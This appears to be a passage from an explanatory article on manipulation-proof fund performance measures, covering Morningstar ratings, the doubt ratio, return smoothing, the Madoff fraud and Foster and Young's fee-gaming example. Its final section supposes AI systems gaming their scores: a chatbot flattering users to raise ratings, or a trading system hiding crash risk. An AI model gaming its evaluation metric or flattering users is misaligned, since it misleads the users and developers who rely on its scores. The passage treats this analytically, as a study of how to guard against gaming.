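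Morningstar awards stars by ranking each fund against others in the same category over three, five and ten years. The top 10% receive five stars and the bottom 10% receive one. This method still appears to be in force. When announcing changes to a separate rating for April 2026, Morningstar (2025) said it had no plans to change the star rating, and the 2023 document remains on the firm's 2026 list of *Methodology Documents*.

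Morningstar chose its risk parameter differently from Goetzmann and colleagues. Its analysts judged that the resulting rankings fit the risk tolerance of typical retail investors, and the firm applies the same value to every category. A single value cannot suit every benchmark. For example, a bond benchmark with a premium of 2% and a volatility of 5% has a ρ of 8. At ρ = 3, a fund that holds it scores about 1.6%, and an uninformed manager could raise that to 2.7% by taking about 2.7 times as much of the same risk. Borrowing limits would stop most mutual funds from going that far, but a manager could still add some risk by buying riskier bonds.

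The choice of ρ can also decide which of two funds ranks higher. In *The Ratings Game*, Stutzer compared a volatile fund with a broad share index from 1980 to 2001. The fund averaged 1.99% a month with a standard deviation of 10.83%, and the index averaged 1.21% with a standard deviation of 4.52%. Morningstar's measure gives the fund −9.1% and the index +4.3%. The fund would rank first with any ρ below about 1.42.

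### The penalty for tail risk

Stutzer also approximated Morningstar's ranking with a simpler formula, the average log excess return minus its variance. It ranked about 1,300 US funds that invest in large companies in nearly the same order as the full formula, with a rank correlation of 99.999%. For ordinary share funds, then, the measure depends almost entirely on the average and variance of returns.

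Maillard examined how much the shape of the return distribution can affect the measure. If log returns follow a bell curve, the measure deducts ρσ²/2 from the fund's expected excess return, where σ is the volatility of log returns. He used a standard method for reshaping a bell curve to generate returns with the same volatility but more tail risk. He varied the skewness, which is negative when extreme losses outweigh extreme gains, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how much more often extreme returns occur than under a bell curve.

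Maillard's main case uses ρ = 3 and a monthly volatility of 6%, or about 21% a year, which is typical of a diversified share portfolio. The basic deduction is then about 6.5 percentage points a year. Each unit of excess kurtosis increases the deduction by less than 0.1% of its size, and each unit of negative skewness increases it by about 3%. A skewness of −1 therefore lowers a fund's score by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Both effects grow substantially with volatility or ρ. Doubling volatility roughly doubles the effect of skewness and more than quadruples that of kurtosis. Maillard adds that other ways of generating tail risk might give different results.

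These small numbers are consistent with the three-outcome example, because the variance of log returns already includes much of the penalty for large losses. The put seller's ordinary returns have a lower standard deviation than the index's (19.8% compared with 21.3%), but its log returns have a higher one (22.7% compared with 21.0%). By the proof above, the total penalty is large enough to cancel the gain from selling options at fair prices. An evaluator who wants to penalize tail risk more could raise ρ, but uninformed managers could then improve their scores by holding more cash.

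## Using the measure on real funds and what still gets past it

Evaluators can use the manipulation-proof measure to screen funds as well as to rank them. They can compare each fund's scores at different values of ρ to find records that look too good to be true.

### The doubt ratio

A fund's Θ falls as ρ rises, and it falls faster if the fund's returns are volatile. In a 2010 working paper that Rácz describes, Brown, Kang, In and Lee used this to screen hedge funds. They calculated a "doubt ratio" from each fund's scores at ρ = 2 and ρ = 3:

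doubt ratio = Θ(2) / (Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2

This estimates the ρ at which the fund's score would reach zero, so that an investor would like the fund no better than cash. The denominator is the drop in the score when ρ rises from 2 to 3. Dividing Θ(2) by that drop gives the number of further increases of one in ρ needed to reach zero, and the 2 is the starting value of ρ. For example, one Hungarian fund in Rácz's data scored 4.35% at ρ = 2 and 2.16% at ρ = 3, so its doubt ratio is about 4. Its score at ρ = 4 was −0.03%, which is almost zero.

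Brown and colleagues also used a simpler approximation, in which Θ is the average log excess return minus (ρ − 1)/2 times the variance. The doubt ratio is then roughly

2 × average ÷ variance + 1

A fund whose monthly excess returns average 0.6% with a standard deviation of 3% has a doubt ratio of about 14. If both figures are 0.8%, the ratio is about 251. A share index with an annual premium of 8% and a volatility of 20% has a ratio of about 4. Few estimates of investors' risk aversion go far above 10, so even extraordinarily cautious investors should prefer a fund with a ratio of 251 to cash. Real opportunities that good are rare, but a manager can easily make a fund look like one by smoothing or inventing returns.

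At the 5% significance level, 34 of the 1,710 hedge funds that Brown and colleagues examined had doubt ratios above 150. Other statistical tests for manipulated returns also flagged 27 of the 34, or about 80%. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the managers did anything wrong, because a fund with unusually steady returns can look suspicious on several tests.

The results also varied by strategy. The screen flagged seven of 135 event-driven funds, which bet on events such as takeovers, and three of 55 fixed-income arbitrage funds, which bet on price differences between bonds. It flagged none of the 178 managed futures and global macro funds. Those funds mostly trade contracts with public prices, so their managers have less room to smooth returns. But their returns also tend to be volatile, which keeps the doubt ratio low even if their managers are no more honest than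 others.

Volatility matters this much because the doubt ratio is approximately one plus twice the Sharpe ratio divided by the standard deviation. A manager can therefore change the doubt ratio by borrowing or holding cash. If the fund with a ratio of 251 quadruples its positions with borrowed money, its ratio drops to about 63, well below the threshold. If an investor puts 5% in the fund with a ratio of 14 and the rest in cash, the combination's ratio is over 250, although nobody has manipulated anything. A high doubt ratio is thus a reason to investigate a fund, and a low one is weak evidence that the fund is clean.

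### How much the rankings change

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of measure matters in practice (Canepa, González and Skinner review the evidence in *Hedge Fund Strategies*, 2019). Eling and Schuhmacher found in 2007 that the Sharpe ratio ranked hedge funds almost identically to twelve alternative measures, but a 2013 study found that common measures ranked hedge fund strategies inconsistently. For cryptocurrency funds, *Performance measurement of crypto funds* (2023) reports that alpha and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a previous peak) rank funds differently from the Sharpe ratio.

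Θ and the Sharpe ratio can rank funds differently even when the funds are honest and have ordinary returns. Suppose one fund has an average excess return of 4% a year with a standard deviation of 4%, and another has an average of 9% with a standard deviation of 15%. The first has the higher Sharpe ratio (1.0 compared with 0.6), but with ρ = 3 the second has the higher Θ (about 5.6% compared with 3.8%). An investor who must hold one of them as it stands should therefore prefer the second, but one who can borrow cheaply should prefer the first, because tripling its positions would raise its Θ to about 9.8%.

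In *Persistent Doubt*, González, Papageorgiou and Skinner (2016) ranked hedge funds by several performance measures and compared the top fifth on each measure with the middle fifth. The top funds by Sharpe ratio, alpha or information ratio kept outperforming throughout the sample period. The top funds by a version of Θ had a smaller and less persistent advantage. But the top funds by Sharpe ratio or information ratio also had persistently high doubt ratios, which was much less true of the top funds by alpha or Θ.

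This suggests that some of the persistence in Sharpe ratios comes from manipulated or smoothed returns. However, part of the result is arithmetic, because the doubt ratio rises with the Sharpe ratio and falls with volatility. Funds with high Sharpe ratios will therefore tend to have high doubt ratios even if every manager is honest.

Canepa and colleagues used Θ to study hedge funds from 2001 to 2012. The top fifth outperformed the middle fifth for only six months, whereas earlier studies using other methods had found two or three years. They calculated Θ at many values of ρ because Billio and colleagues had found that, when ρ is low, Θ mostly reflects a fund's average return and takes too little account of the shape of its returns.

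Rácz ranked 32 Hungarian funds using daily returns from April 2010 to April 2017, and some funds' ranks changed a lot when ρ changed. The fund with a doubt ratio of 4 ranked 8th at ρ = 2, 10th at ρ = 3 and 16th at ρ = 4. Another fell from 2nd to 7th. A steadier fund, with a doubt ratio of about 38, scored between 4.7% and 5.0% throughout and rose from 6th to 5th.

Evaluators are supposed to set ρ from a benchmark, but many hedge funds have no obvious one. Rácz notes that funds of the type in the Hungarian sample aim for positive returns in all conditions and don't track an index. A fund's stated strategy may not help much in choosing one either. *Hedge Fund Performance, Classification with Machine Learning, and Managerial Implications* (Platanakis, Stafylas and colleagues, 2025) grouped 1,250 hedge funds by the risk and return patterns in their records. For most strategies, these groups did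 not match the labels the funds reported.

### False reporting

The proof behind the manipulation-proof measure assumes that the reported returns are real. The formula implies that managers can raise their scores by smoothing returns, although Rácz writes that they cannot. For example, the fund that returned +24% and −8% when the interest rate was zero scored 5.5% with ρ = 2. Returns of 6.8% in both years would have left its investors with the same amount of money. If the manager reports those returns instead, the score rises to 6.6%.

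Smoothing distorts Θ less than it distorts the Sharpe ratio. Suppose a fund's monthly log excess returns average 0.6% with a standard deviation of 3%, and the manager halves the reported standard deviation without changing the average. The Sharpe ratio doubles, but with ρ = 3, Θ rises only from about 6.1% to 6.9% a year. Smoothing cannot raise Θ by more than the formula's deduction for volatility, which is about 1.1 percentage points here. The doubt ratio rises much more sharply, from 14 to about 54.

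One sign of smoothing is autocorrelation, meaning each month's return resembles the previous month's. Van Dyk, van Vuuren and Heymans (2014) explain in *The Bias Ratio As A Hedge Fund Fraud Indicator* that a manager can undervalue the portfolio in very good months to hold back some gains for worse ones. But autocorrelation also appears when a fund holds assets that rarely trade, because their recorded prices lag behind their true values. Van Dyk and colleagues cite an estimate that managers' discretion accounts for 24% of the autocorrelation in hedge fund returns and the underlying assets for 76%.

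Evaluators can partly undo smoothing before calculating a score. Platanakis and colleagues use a standard method that treats each reported return as a mixture of the true return and the previous month's reported return:

estimated true return = (reported return − φ × previous reported return) ÷ (1 − φ)

where φ measures the autocorrelation. If φ is 0.4 and a fund reports +1% followed by −1%, the estimated true return for the second month is −2.3%. This correction works whether the cause is a dishonest manager or slow prices. It cannot recover losses that the manager never reports at all.

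Bernard Madoff's fraud was of this more serious kind. He ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, and invented the returns. According to *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024), Fairfield Sentry, a fund that channelled money to Madoff, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.47 from December 1990 to October 2008, more than five times the long-run figure for the S&P 500. Θ would have done little to protect investors. For example, if a fund had that Sharpe ratio and a monthly standard deviation of 0.7%, the risk deduction at ρ = 3 would lower its Θ by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The fund's doubt ratio would be about 205, however, so the screen would have flagged it.

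A warning sign helps only if someone investigates it. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, found that the agency had conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's business without uncovering the fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized* quotes a summary of his findings that describes the complaints the SEC received from 1992 onwards as "detailed and credible". Enforcement staff caught Madoff in lies several times but did not pursue the inconsistencies.

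Researchers have since built further screens on the same intuition. *A Financial Fraud Detection Indicator for Investors* (Bernard, El Mekkaoui de Freitas and Maillet, 2022), for example, uses a different performance measure to look for returns that are too good to be true. But a manager who invents returns can also invent some volatility. If the made-up returns average 1.2% a month with a standard deviation of 3%, the doubt ratio is only about 28, while Θ at ρ = 3 is over 13% a year. To catch this, an evaluator has to confirm independently that the fund's assets exist and are worth what the manager reports.

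### Short records and performance fees

Even if every reported return is accurate, a manager with no skill can have an excellent record for several years. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young describe an imaginary manager, Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat Treasury bills by 10% a year. Oz sells bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening by year-end, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. Each bet costs the buyer $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event happens.

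The investors' money and the proceeds from the sales together cover 111 of these bets. Oz puts the whole amount into Treasury bills that pay 4%. If the event does not happen, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If it happens, Oz pays the buyers $111 million and the investors have about $4.5 million left.

Foster and Young calculate that Oz, who charges the usual 2% fee and 20% bonus, can expect to earn over $19 million in five years and has a 59% chance of avoiding a crash in that time.

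Over a long enough record, the manipulation-proof measure gives this strategy the right score. With ρ = 2 and before fees, a fund that crashes once every ten years has a Θ of about −115% a year, compared with zero for cash. But a five-year record without a crash scores +10.5% at any value of ρ. The returns in this record are identical, so the doubt ratio is infinite and an evaluator would notice it immediately. Oz could avoid this by keeping investors' money in a share index fund and selling bets on something unrelated to shares. With an index premium of 8% and volatility of 20%, the doubt ratio for years without a crash would then be only about 9.

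Foster and Young show that a manager can imitate any amount of outperformance in this way. To multiply the fund's value relative to the benchmark by x each year, the manager sells bets that the fund loses with probability 1 − 1/x and uses the proceeds as collateral for more of them. At fair prices, the fund then has x times the benchmark's value if it wins the bets and nothing if it loses. The chance of winning every year for T years is 1/x^T. For 10% outperformance a year over five years, this is 1/1.1⁵, or 62%. The table shows the chance for other targets.

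| Yearly outperformance | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Measuring returns more often does not help, although it is an effective defence against using options to raise the Sharpe ratio. A manager can split a yearly target into 365 daily ones and be just as likely to meet all of them as to meet the yearly one.

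These odds make good records hard to interpret. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 managers can really outperform by 10% a year, and the other 900 imitate them. After five years, about 559 of the imitators still have perfect records, so only 15% of the managers with perfect records have any skill.

Investors could try to drive out the imitators by changing how they pay managers. One option is to pay only for the final result. Foster and Young consider a fee of 20% of the total outperformance after ten years, during which the benchmark doubles. On a $100 million fund, a manager who imitates 3% yearly outperformance has a 74% chance of collecting about $13.8 million. Investors could also require managers to put their own money in the fund. But managers can cancel this exposure with private trades, and even if they don't, an unskilled manager's expected wealth remains the same fraction of a skilled manager's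 as it was without the stake.

Penalties put off skilled managers as well as unskilled ones. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million, which the investors keep if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can outperform by 10% a year could have invested that money instead and made an extra $6.1 million over five years, so the deposit is worthwhile only if the fee is higher than that. An unskilled manager has a 38% chance of losing the deposit and a 62% chance of collecting the fee, so the gamble is also worth taking if the fee exceeds $6.1 million. This reasoning applies to managers who care only about their average outcome. A penalty could still deter an unskilled manager who is afraid of losing the deposit.

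Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, extend the result to any pay scheme based on returns. They find that unskilled managers can capture a substantial share of the fees meant for skilled ones even when investors delay payments, impose penalties or claw back earlier bonuses.

They also acknowledge that some performance measures cannot be manipulated. This is consistent with the previous point because Θ's guarantee concerns the average over all possible outcomes, including the crash, while managers earn fees after good outcomes and return little or nothing after bad ones. For the guarantee to apply to pay, investors would have to make each year's bonus or penalty proportional to that year's contribution to the average inside Θ. With ρ = 2, if Oz received $1 million for each successful year, Oz would owe about $224 million after a crash. No manager could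 pay that, and capping the penalty at a lower amount leaves room for gaming.

Foster and Young conclude that investors need to see managers' positions and strategies as well as their returns. Anyone who saw Oz's positions would know that a single event could leave the fund owing $111 million. Real portfolios are harder to read, and *The Hedge Fund Game* warns that it is extremely difficult to design measures of risk exposure that managers cannot get around with derivatives.

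### Scores for AI systems

Like Goetzmann and colleagues, developers who train or rank AI systems by a score can ask how a system without the desired ability could raise it. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) presents a trading system that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The evaluation includes the Sharpe ratio, the correlation with a benchmark and the maximum drawdown. Because the Sharpe ratio uses daily returns, a system could gain little by reshaping them with options. But a strategy with a hidden crash risk could do well on all three measures until the crash.

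The proof for Θ does not apply to most other AI tasks. It relies on market prices for every outcome, which ensure that an uninformed manager can gain in one outcome only by giving up something of equal value in another. A chatbot that developers score by user ratings has no such constraint, so it might raise its ratings by flattering users without lowering any other part of its score.

Manheim suggests some defences that do not depend on prices, such as keeping metrics secret, choosing them at random or deciding on them only after the work is done. These methods make a score harder to target but don't guarantee that gaming will fail, and Manheim notes that secrecy can conflict with fairness and transparency.
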